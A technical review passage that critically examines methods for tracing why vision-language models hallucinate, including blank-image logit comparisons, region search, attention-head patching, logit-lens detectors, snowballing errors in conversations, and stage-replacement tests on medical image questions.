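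### Comparing the photo with a blank image

Zhang and colleagues, who relabelled the "steel" objects, used token scores to test whether language priors cause errors about colour, material and state. Their system, VISOR, dates from August 2026. It puts a question such as "Is the jacket leather?" to a model twice, once with the real photo and once with a plain grey square. Each time it records the logits of "yes" and "no", which are the raw scores the model gives these words before converting them to probabilities. This gives two scores and a difference:

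real-image score = logit(yes, with photo) − logit(no, with photo)

blank-image score = logit(yes, with grey square) − logit(no, with grey square)

image's contribution ≈ real-image score − blank-image score

A score of 2 means "yes" is about seven times as likely as "no". If the score is 2 with the photo and 0.5 with the grey square, the photo contributed about 1.5. The subtraction follows from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the evidence's contribution.

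The main test used 3,597 questions whose right answer was "no", so every "yes" was a hallucination. With three models, that makes 10,791 samples. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with hallucination. The error rates and the highest possible correlations are calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Correlation of real-image score | Highest possible correlation | Correlation of blank-image score |
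|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5% | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0% | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual signal, not the language prior, drives these errors. The correlations for the real-image score don't support this, because that score determines the answer. The model says "yes" when the score is above zero, and "yes" is always the wrong answer to these questions. The score therefore separates right from wrong answers perfectly, whatever caused the errors. A rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. Its maximum, which occurs when separation is perfect, is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. All three published correlations match this maximum to three decimal places, so they provide no information beyond the error rates.

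The real-image score also contains the prior. Suppose the blank-image score is 3 and the photo contributes −1. The real-image score is then 2, and the model wrongly answers "yes". The real-image score predicts this error even though the prior caused it and the photo lowered the score.

The weak result for the blank-image score is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the definitions. A randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher blank-image score than a randomly chosen right answer about 62% of the time for Qwen and 54% for the other two models. This probability is called the AUROC, and 50% would be chance. So what a model would say without the photo is a poor guide to which individual answers are wrong.

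Zhang and colleagues also report that a classifier using only the blank-image score was right 58.5% to 59.0% of the time, against a baseline of 57.9%. But 57.9% is the share of the full 6,212 questions whose right answer is "no", so the classifier seems to have predicted the right answer to each question, not whether the model hallucinated. On those "no" questions alone, always predicting that the model is right would succeed 63% to 75% of the time.

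Pooling the questions also hides a difference between colours and materials. Across 49 colour words, those with higher blank-image scores had higher error rates (a correlation of 0.42), but materials showed almost no relationship (0.03). Subtracting a multiple of the blank-image score reduced wrong "yes" answers about colour by 12 to 17 points, but did nothing for materials in two of the three models. Part of the gain for colours came from the models saying "yes" less often in general, since Qwen's accuracy rose only from 73.9% to 75.1%. Still, these results suggest that priors contribute to errors about colour.

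In 278 samples, the blank-image score favoured "yes" and the real-image score favoured "no". The model hallucinated in none of them, but this was guaranteed, because it answers "no" whenever the real-image score favours "no". Calculating how often a real image overcomes the prior would also require the number of samples in which both scores favoured "yes".

#### Is a grey square a fair test?

The choice of a grey image doesn't seem to matter much. Scores with black, white and random-noise images correlated above 0.90 with the grey-image scores in all three models, and scores with no image also agreed with the grey-image scores for Qwen and InternVL.

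But none of these images contains a jacket. When a model is shown a grey square and asked whether the jacket is leather, "no" is a sensible answer even if the model strongly associates jackets with leather. That could lower the blank-image scores. A uniform shift wouldn't affect the correlations, but it would affect the argument about materials, which relies on the worst material words having blank-image scores of zero or below.

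A blank image also can't trigger associations that depend on the scene. A model might call a jacket leather because its wearer is on a motorbike. That is a language prior, but VISOR would attribute it to the image because the motorbike appears only in the photo. A fairer comparison would cover only the jacket.

#### Looking at earlier layers

Zhang and colleagues also examined each of Qwen's 36 layers, which process the input in sequence. A classifier trained on the activations at layer 28 wrongly answered "yes" to questions about materials 10.8 percentage points less often than the model did, but it missed true cases 5.6 points more often. Some information about the material had therefore reached layer 28 without affecting the final answer. This is evidence against a simple failure of visual perception, but the researchers can't tell whether the later layers translate the visual information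 badly or learned associations displace it.

The paper's other evidence from the layers is weaker. For the worst material words, the average yes-minus-no score divided by the standard deviation fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 by the last layer. The paper treats this ratio as a measure of signal quality, but the ratio would be infinite if every photo scored exactly −3, even though those scores would contain no information about any photo.

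### Finding the image regions behind a word

Comparing a full image with none can also hide an effect, because a word's probability may rise and then fall as one adds regions of the image. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for its method, EAGLE, which adds the regions gradually.

EAGLE divides the image into up to 64 small regions and keeps the model's answer fixed. It then scores a set of regions S for a chosen word:

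score(S) = P(word, with only S) + [1 − P(word, with everything except S)]

The first part of EAGLE's score measures whether the regions are enough to produce the word, and the second measures whether the word depends on them. If the word has a probability of 0.8 with only those regions and 0.3 without them, the score is 1.5 out of a possible 2. EAGLE starts with the region that scores highest, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 2,080 evaluations.

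#### Testing the regions on wrong answers

The team tested EAGLE on wrong yes-or-no answers from RePOPE, the relabelled version of POPE. They searched for the image regions that mattered most to the correct answer and removed regions until the model gave it. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 74% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 42% for the best competing method. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had mistaken a surfboard for a snowboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon behind a fork until the head of the fork was removed. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) similarly reports that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens largely fixed the hallucinations.

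These are interventions, so they show the answer depended on those regions. But there are only two possible answers, and the search looks for whatever favours the other one. Running the same search on correct answers would be a useful control. If removing 10% of the image also made most of those wrong, the corrections would be weak evidence of why the model hallucinated.

In a separate check on objects that were in the picture, EAGLE's highest-ranked point fell inside the box around the named object 78% to 81% of the time, so it usually locates an object when the model correctly names it.

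#### Deciding between image and prior

EAGLE also estimates whether a word depends on the image at all. It records the word's probability at each step as it adds image regions, subtracts the lowest of these probabilities from each one, and sums the differences. A high total suggests that the model relied on the image for that word, while a low total suggests that it relied on the language prior.

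The paper's pseudocode differs from its formula for this calculation, and instead measures how far each probability falls below the highest one. Suppose one word has probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 over four steps, and another has 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The formula gives 1.8 for the first word and 0.6 for the second, while the pseudocode gives 0.6 and 1.8, so the ranking is reversed.

Both versions also start with one region already in place. If that region alone raises the probability of "kettle" from 10% to 90%, and the probability then stays at 90%, the total is zero. EAGLE would then attribute the word to the language prior even though the word depended on the image.

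Like Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' score, EAGLE can misclassify text-context bias as a language prior, because the question and any retrieved passage stay in the prompt throughout.

### Replacing the output of attention heads

A model generates each token by combining information from earlier tokens, including those that represent parts of the image. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. Every layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can replace the output of one head and see how the model's response changes.

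Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used this technique, called path patching, to study questions with a false premise. For example, a question might presuppose a toaster when the photo shows a kettle. Their benchmark, MMMC, pairs each of these questions with a neutral one about the same image. They measured how far the model favoured the false answer:

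advantage = log P(false answer) − log P(correct answer)

They then ran the misleading question again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the neutral question:

head's importance = advantage before replacement − advantage after replacement

If the advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the head's importance is 0.6, and the researchers say the head drives hallucination. If the advantage rises, the head resists hallucination. They averaged the results over 256 questions for each of five open models.

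In all five, the driving heads had greater total importance than the resisting heads, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Resistance was also more concentrated. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of the resisting total, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14% of the driving total. This could explain why misleading text often overrides the image.

The importance scores come from probabilities, so the team also checked actual answers by setting the outputs of the strongest driving heads to zero. The table shows how often the models followed the false premise on MMMC, and on a second benchmark that the team hadn't used to choose the heads:

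| Model | Driving heads turned off | MMMC, before | MMMC, after | Second benchmark, before | Second benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8% | 22.5% | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5% | 25.9% | 44.6% | 39.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0% | 42.9% | 94.0% | 75.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4% | 22.4% | 94.8% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4% | 66.1% | 99.2% | 95.0% |

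Turning off the resisting heads increased the errors, while turning off the same number of random heads changed little. The random heads came from every layer, but the driving heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, so choosing random heads from those layers would have been a stricter control. Most of the errors remained in four of the five models, so the chosen heads are only part of the cause.

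The researchers had planted the false premise, so they had a good idea of what caused the errors before they looked inside the model. This makes their evidence unusually strong. However, the models also got between 22% and 37% of the neutral questions wrong, so some of the errors might have occurred without the premise.

Path patching is less useful for tracing a single claim. To apply it to the blue kettle, an evaluator would need to run the model with and without the passage, and comparing the two answers would already show whether the passage affected the answer. Patching then shows where in the network the passage had its effect, which helps someone modifying the model more than someone attributing the error.

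A simple classifier trained on the resisting heads' activations may be more helpful to evaluators. It detected whether a question conflicts with the image with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95, and it needs only one run per question. It doesn't show whether the model followed the image or the question, so the evaluator would still have to compare the answer with both.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* applies patching to conflicts between an image and learned knowledge, swapping activations between the original and recoloured pictures. In four of the five models, the layers that mattered most were in the second half of the network.

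### Separating support from the image and from earlier words

A model may mention toothbrushes in a bathroom because they are in the photo or because it has just written "sink". In *VisER*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two kinds of support to detect hallucinated objects.

VisER uses a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its internal representation of each part of the image. This gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and a patch showing a kettle should give a fairly high probability to "kettle". VisER combines two scores:

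visual evidence = similarity between object and context × gate

visual reliance = image support / (image support + text support)

VisER = α × visual evidence + (1 − α) × visual reliance

The context is the model's internal state just before it begins to answer. The gate increases with the total probability that the logit lens gives the object's name across the image. Image support is the average similarity between the object and the image patches, weighted towards patches where the logit lens gives the object's name a higher probability. Text support is the average similarity between the name and the words most similar to it earlier in the answer, up to a maximum of ten. The weight α is between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the model.

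The visual reliance and visual evidence scores can help detect different mistakes. In one photo of a skateboarder, the false word "ski" had high visual reliance because of the poles and the body's movement, but its visual evidence was low. In a bathroom photo, "toothbrushes" fitted the scene and had high visual evidence, but low visual reliance.

Some design choices limit what the scores can show. The weights in image support always add up to about 1, so this support can be high even if the object's name has a tiny probability everywhere in the image. The gate should compensate for this, but it never falls below 0.5, so a complete lack of visual evidence can at most halve the first score.

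#### How well VisER works

VisER was tested on eight open models that described 500 photos from MSCOCO. Its average AUROC was 84.9% for the four main models and 81.7% for the other four, about 4 points above the best competing method in each group. On a balanced set of 4,990 objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER classified 78.7% correctly, compared with 67.8% for asking the model whether each object was in the photo.

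These results show that VisER is fairly good at detecting absent objects, but not that it identifies why the model mentioned them. To test that, the team recalculated the scores after replacing the image, shuffling it or removing the support from earlier words. These are the AUROCs for the two LLaVA-1.5 models:

| Condition | Visual evidence, 7B | Visual reliance, 7B | Visual evidence, 13B | Visual reliance, 13B |
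|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Blank image | 67.7% | 70.9% | 55.6% | 68.3% |
| Shuffled image | 74.3% | 74.4% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| No support from earlier words | 83.9% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

The last row follows from the formulas. If text support is zero, visual reliance is almost exactly 1 for every object, so it can't distinguish real objects from false ones. Visual evidence doesn't use the earlier words, so it can't change.

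The blank-image row shows that visual reliance still separates real from false objects fairly well without a picture, so much of its success doesn't come from the image. Word position may partly explain this. Later words have more earlier words to resemble, which tends to raise their text support, and hallucinated objects also tend to come later. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues say they don't claim calibrated causal attribution, which seems right.

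### Why attention is weak evidence

Many detectors assume that a model gives less attention to the image when it mentions an object that isn't there. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across 4,397 real objects and 1,842 hallucinated ones, the model gave more attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 when it mentioned the real ones. Using this attention to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of up to 74%.

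In *Same Attention, Different Truths* (CVPR 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference in layers 20 to 27 of the same model, where attention to the image was highest. Their supplement reports the same result in the peak layers of three other models.

Both findings could be right, since they concern different layers, but the first may also be partly an effect of word order. *HaloProbe* (2026) points out that attention to the image falls as an answer gets longer. When its researchers compared words at the same position, the hallucinated objects often received as much attention as the real ones or more. These invented figures show how the overall average can reverse:

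| Position in answer | Real objects | Their average attention | Hallucinated objects | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 30% | 10 | 32% |
| Late | 50 | 10% | 50 | 12% |
| Overall | 140 | 23% | 60 | 15% |

The hallucinated objects receive more attention than the real ones at both early and late positions, but less overall because most of them come late, where attention is lower (Simpson's paradox).

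A detector can still rely on word order if models always mention the clearest objects first. But *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that this shortcut fails when the order of objects changes, and that two attention-based detectors then fall behind methods that examine the model's internal representations.

Even an accurate measure of attention wouldn't identify the cause of an error, because it shows which tokens a model drew on but not what information it took from them. For example, a model that wrongly describes a kettle as blue might attend heavily to the kettle in the photo to locate it, but take the colour from the accompanying passage. Some models also attend heavily to tokens that contain little useful information.

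#### Checking what the attended regions contain

Wang and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to the image regions that received the most attention. For a real suitcase, the decoded words included fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated mobile phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that didn't decode to anything like a phone. Flagging objects as hallucinated when their names didn't match the words decoded from the three most attended regions gave a precision of 79% and a recall of 80% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures fell to 69% and 71% for Qwen2-VL-7B, because the logit lens produced meaningful words only in that model's last one or two layers.

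The researchers then tried to find the cause by masking the image regions the model had attended to most and having it describe the image again. They attributed the error to unclear visual evidence if the false object disappeared from the new description, and to a prior about what usually appears in such a scene if it remained. By this test, LLaVA-1.5-7B made about two visual errors for every one caused by a prior.

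That ratio is uncertain because the model may just have left the object out of its new description. In one example, masking removed a false bicycle from the description of a garden scene, but the new description was also shorter and no longer mentioned a parked car. Masking random regions would help show how often this happens. If a false object remains after masking, that doesn't prove it came from a prior either, because the model might have misread another unclear region.

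### Access and known causes

An evaluator can use the first two methods in the table without a model's weights, if its provider returns the necessary scores. The other three need open weights or the developer's cooperation:

| Method | Access needed | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| VISOR's two scores | Logits for "yes" and "no" | Human labels for each attribute |
| EAGLE | Probabilities of chosen words in a fixed answer | Removing image regions, and known locations of objects |
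| Path patching | Weights and activations | Errors after a planted false premise |
| VisER | Activations and output layer | Labels for objects, and blank or shuffled images |
| Logit lens on attended regions | Attention, activations and output layer | Labels for objects, and masked regions |

Only the path-patching study used errors whose likely cause the researchers had introduced themselves, and it covered just one cause, a false premise in the question. The other studies labeled whether an answer was wrong, but not why.

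Researchers could test the other methods with planted errors too. They could take photos in which a model names the colour of an object correctly, add a passage that gives the wrong colour, and keep the cases where the answer changes to match the passage. A second set could use photos dimmed until the model names the wrong colour, with no passage. A method that separates image errors from text errors should give clearly different results for the two sets. VisER would need changes to pass this test, because its text score covers only the words the model has already written, not the passage.

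## Errors that begin in the image and continue in the model's own text

Once a model misdescribes an image, its later claims can follow from that description instead of from the image. The mistake can spread this way through long answers, step-by-step reasoning and conversations.

### One misread bar and four wrong claims

Suppose a shop sold 40 kettles in March and aimed for 30% growth in April. The owner gives a model these figures with a bar chart of April's sales and asks whether the shop met its target. The chart shows 50 kettles, but the model reads 60 and then calculates correctly from there:

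| Step | Correct version | Verdict of the chart and question | Verdict of the earlier steps and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop sold 60 kettles in April | 50 | Contradiction | Neutral |
| 2. Sales rose by 20 | 10 | Contradiction | Entailment |
| 3. That is a rise of 50% | 25% | Contradiction | Entailment |
| 4. The shop met its target | It missed it | Contradiction | Entailment |

A judge that treats the model's earlier text as evidence would accept steps 2 to 4. That text isn't an evidence item, because nobody supplied it. The mistake is easy to make in a conversation, where earlier answers go back into the model's input.

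The answer has four errors, but three of them follow from the first, a misreading of the bar. Counting all four measures how much of the answer is wrong. Tracing them to their origin is more useful to a developer, because reading the bar correctly would fix all four claims. An evaluator who assigned each claim to its immediate source would attribute one error to the image and three to the text, and might conclude that the chart was a minor problem.

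The count by claim also depends on how much the model writes. If it had answered only that the shop met its target, it would have made one false claim instead of four. Another model might read 50 correctly but calculate the rise as 40%, which makes only steps 3 and 4 wrong. The count would show half as many errors for this model as for the first, although each made one mistake.

Checking only the final answer can miss the misreading. If the model had read 45, its first three steps would be wrong, but it would still correctly conclude that the shop missed its target.

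Researchers who sort wrong answers by origin often find that the error began with a misread image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that perception errors made up 67.0% of errors. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), they made up 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. Comparing these shares between models requires care because they always add up to 100%, so when one falls, another must rise. The training method in *ThinkWise* (2026) lowered the share of perception errors by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of calculation errors rose by 8.5. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the model became worse at arithmetic.

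### Putting a false statement into the conversation

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model's earlier mistake leads to another. They had three models describe images, then asked about details the models had got wrong. Among questions a model answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the new answers repeated the earlier mistake. The models could therefore answer from the image but followed their own descriptions instead. The immediate cause of the second error was text, even though the first was an error about the image.

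For a larger test, ChatGPT wrote false image descriptions for 4,973 questions, and the researchers presented each one as the model's own earlier answer. They compared this with asking the question alone, and for most models also with a true description and an irrelevant exchange:

| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description | Flip rate |
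|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 20.0% | 71.7% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | – | – | 52.0% | 23.3% |

The flip rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly on their own:

flip rate = answers that switch to the planted error / answers that were correct without the description

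The irrelevant exchange did little harm, so the longer conversation can't explain the collapse. GPT-4V was affected much less, although it refused about 12% of the questions when they were asked alone, which lowered its starting score. The models didn't write the false descriptions, so the test measures how strongly such descriptions mislead them, but not how often they are misled by false descriptions of their own.

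Telling LLaVA to answer from the image didn't help, and its accuracy after a false description fell slightly, to 13.4%. Blending its usual prediction with one made without the earlier conversation raised accuracy to 32.8%, which is further evidence that the earlier text was causing errors.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the idea to six turns and newer models. The first two turns ask about the picture. The third presupposes something false, the fourth refers back to it with words like "it", and the fifth asks for an inference from it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. These are the accuracies on 2,000 conversations:

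| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 37% | 61% | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 35% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 32% | 2% | <1% | <1% | 33% |

The recovery in turn 6 suggests that the models still had the visual information, as Jiang and colleagues conclude. They also conclude that the false history had suppressed it, but each turn asks a different question, so the changes in accuracy also reflect how hard the questions are. GPT-5's accuracy fell 29 points between turns 1 and 2, before the main false premise, and was higher in turn 6 than in turn 1. Asking the same question with and without the history, as Zhong and colleagues did, gives better evidence of the history's effect.

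Errors in the longer conversations were also harder to correct. At turn 5, the blending method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only from 3.15% to 3.30%, and a new method by Jiang and colleagues raised it to 3.50%.

### Does longer reasoning weaken attention to the image?

A model that reasons at length before answering writes more text for later claims to depend on. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception tests. They also gave less attention to the image, and still less as their reasoning grew longer.

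Training might explain part of this difference, so the researchers also varied the length of reasoning within the same model. They limited the number of tokens, added the word "Wait" to make the model continue, or adjusted its internal activations. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. It was highest on perception tasks with short or moderate reasoning, while mathematical tasks benefited from more. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy, so the results don't support a simple rule that less reasoning means fewer hallucinations.

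To summarise this trade-off, Liu and colleagues created RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and a score called RH-AUC. For each reasoning length, R is the score on reasoning and H is the score on perception, where higher means fewer hallucinations. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the results by R, they calculate the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ ½ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

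Ocean-R1-7B had the highest RH-AUC, 0.63, and R1-OneVision-7B had one of the lowest, 0.46. But the paper doesn't specify whether accuracies are scaled separately for each model. If they are, RH-AUC doesn't reflect a model's absolute accuracy. Suppose one model scores 40, 45 and 50 on reasoning at three lengths, and 60, 62 and 58 on perception. Another scores 20, 30 and 40 on reasoning, and 30, 50 and 10 on perception. Both get 0.625, although the first is more accurate on both tasks at every length. This might explain why ThinkLite-VL-7B, with 63.3% on perception and 50.4% on reasoning, has a slightly lower RH-AUC (0.52) than Ocean-R1-3B (0.53), which scores only 52.8% and 45.6%.

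Paying less attention to the image doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, because the model may already have extracted the information it needs. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested this by deleting the image tokens partway through an answer. On a benchmark of visual logic, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 27.9% when they deleted the image after 50 generated tokens, but only to 46.0% when they deleted it after 200. On HallusionBench, deleting it after 200 tokens made almost no difference for any of the eight models tested.

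The HallusionBench result is partly due to Qwen3-VL-4B's short answers, which averaged 109 tokens, so many had ended before the deletion. The logic result is more informative, and its loss of nearly 6 points suggests that some long answers still needed the image.

This experiment also shows a limit of finding causes by removing inputs. If the model has already written "60 kettles", deleting the chart won't change the calculation that follows. An evaluator might conclude that the image had nothing to do with step 4, even though the error began with the image. The activations for earlier words may also retain visual information that the words don't express.

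Showing the image again during reasoning tests more directly whether the model has stopped using it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that doing so at regular intervals improved results by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. The paper calls "visual forgetting" the fundamental cause, but such a small gain is weak evidence for that. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) instead identifies divergent thinking as a key cause.

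In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning with hallucinated objects was usually followed by an answer with hallucinated objects, while clean reasoning was almost always followed by a clean answer. They describe this as a causal analysis, but a confusing picture could cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. To show that errors in the reasoning caused those in the answer, an evaluator has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

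### ClinHallu and the three stages of a medical answer

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made such changes in 7,031 medical-image questions from four existing datasets. Each model writes its answer in three stages: visual recognition (what the image shows), knowledge recall (the relevant medical facts) and reasoning integration (the conclusion from both).

Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a reference version of each stage, and a second model kept only the versions that were correctly formatted and supported the known answer. The researchers then replaced a model's visual stage, knowledge stage or both with the reference versions and had the model finish the answer again. They judged the knowledge stage only after replacing the visual stage, and the reasoning stage only after replacing both, so that they measured new errors rather than errors carried over from earlier stages.

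These are averages over 11 models, with the error rates for the last three datasets partly calculated from the published results for each model:

| Dataset | Errors in visual stage | Errors in knowledge stage | Accuracy gain, visual stage replaced | Accuracy gain, knowledge stage replaced | Accuracy gain, both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 42.9% | 13.7% | 15.5 points | 4.6 points | 20.0 points |
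| PathVQA | 45.6% | 18.6% | 12.7 points | 12.3 points | 22.1 points |
| MedFrameQA | 48.9% | 22.9% | 13.2 points | 15.7 points | 24.7 points |
| MedXpertQA | 60.8% | 43.1% | 13.8 points | 33.4 points | 43.4 points |

The most common type of error isn't always the one that affects the answer most. On MedXpertQA, visual errors were more common than knowledge errors, but correcting the knowledge stage helped far more than correcting the visual stage. Reasoning errors were rarer for most models, averaging 2.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, which also had the fewest visual errors, at 25.8%.

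The gains may overstate the effect of correcting mistakes, because a reference stage can also reveal the answer. One question shows an X-ray of an injured hip and asks which muscle caused the injury. The reference knowledge lists where each candidate muscle attaches to the bone, which makes the question much easier even for a model that had made no factual mistake. Replacing only the incorrect statement would be a fairer test.

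On MedXpertQA, replacing the visual stage fixed 42% of wrong answers but made 22% of right ones wrong. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed anyway. Rerunning the same stages without a replacement would show how many.

The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with two medically trained annotators on about 90% to 92% of the stage labels in a 10% sample, which supports the labels. But the filter checked only the references' format and whether they supported the answer, so a reference could still describe something that isn't in the image.

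The hip case also shows how hard it is to identify a single cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified a fracture in the neck of the thigh bone, generated facts about the gluteus medius and answered with that muscle. The actual injury was a fragment broken off the pelvis where the rectus femoris attaches. Replacing only the knowledge stage didn't fix the answer, but replacing both stages did. Yang and colleagues call this a coupled failure of vision and knowledge, but their example doesn't include a run with only the visual stage replaced. If the model had generated the right facts in that run, the wrong facts would have been a consequence of the visual error.

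### Finding the first wrong step

An evaluator can look for the origin of an error by checking each step twice, once against the supplied image and text, and once against the model's earlier steps:

| Verdict of the supplied evidence | Verdict of the earlier steps | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Any | The step is sound |
| Contradiction | Entailment | An inherited error |
| Contradiction | Neutral or contradiction | A new error |
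| Neutral | Entailment | Only as reliable as the earlier steps |
| Neutral | Neutral or contradiction | Unsupported, and a new error if it is false |

The evaluator then corrects the first new error, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. In the sales example, the evaluator changes "60" to "50" without adding that the shop missed its target. If the model now calculates a 25% rise and reaches the right conclusion, the other three errors depended on the first. The evaluator should repeat this several times and compare the results with reruns that keep "60". If a new error appears, the evaluator can start the same procedure again from there.

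A model's first error can come after the first step of its reasoning. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), a test of reasoning about videos, Gemini 3 Pro made errors most often in the second and third steps.

This procedure needs a judge that can find errors without flagging correct reasoning. *MMErroR* (2026) tests whether models can detect and classify errors in reasoning that contains exactly one. Because every example contains an error, a model that always reported one would detect them all. An evaluator would also need examples of correct reasoning to measure false alarms.

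Correctly identifying the first wrong step shows only where the error appears in the text. The model may have written "60" because it misread the bar or because it was biased toward predicting strong growth. Distinguishing these causes requires further tests on the image, such as asking for the bar's value alone or changing the bar's height.

The procedure can also fail when the written reasoning doesn't show what produced the answer. A model might settle on "yes" first and then write calculations that agree with it, or misread something it never mentions. The first visible error would then be a consequence of a hidden one. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* has a separate category for answers that disagree with the steps before them.

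One check is to replace the written "60" with another wrong value, such as "45". If the model still concludes that the shop met its target, the conclusion didn't depend on that number. If the conclusion changes, the cause is less certain, because the model may have used the new number or read the chart again. The percentage it calculates can help show which, since 45 gives a rise of 12.5% and the chart's 50 gives 25%.
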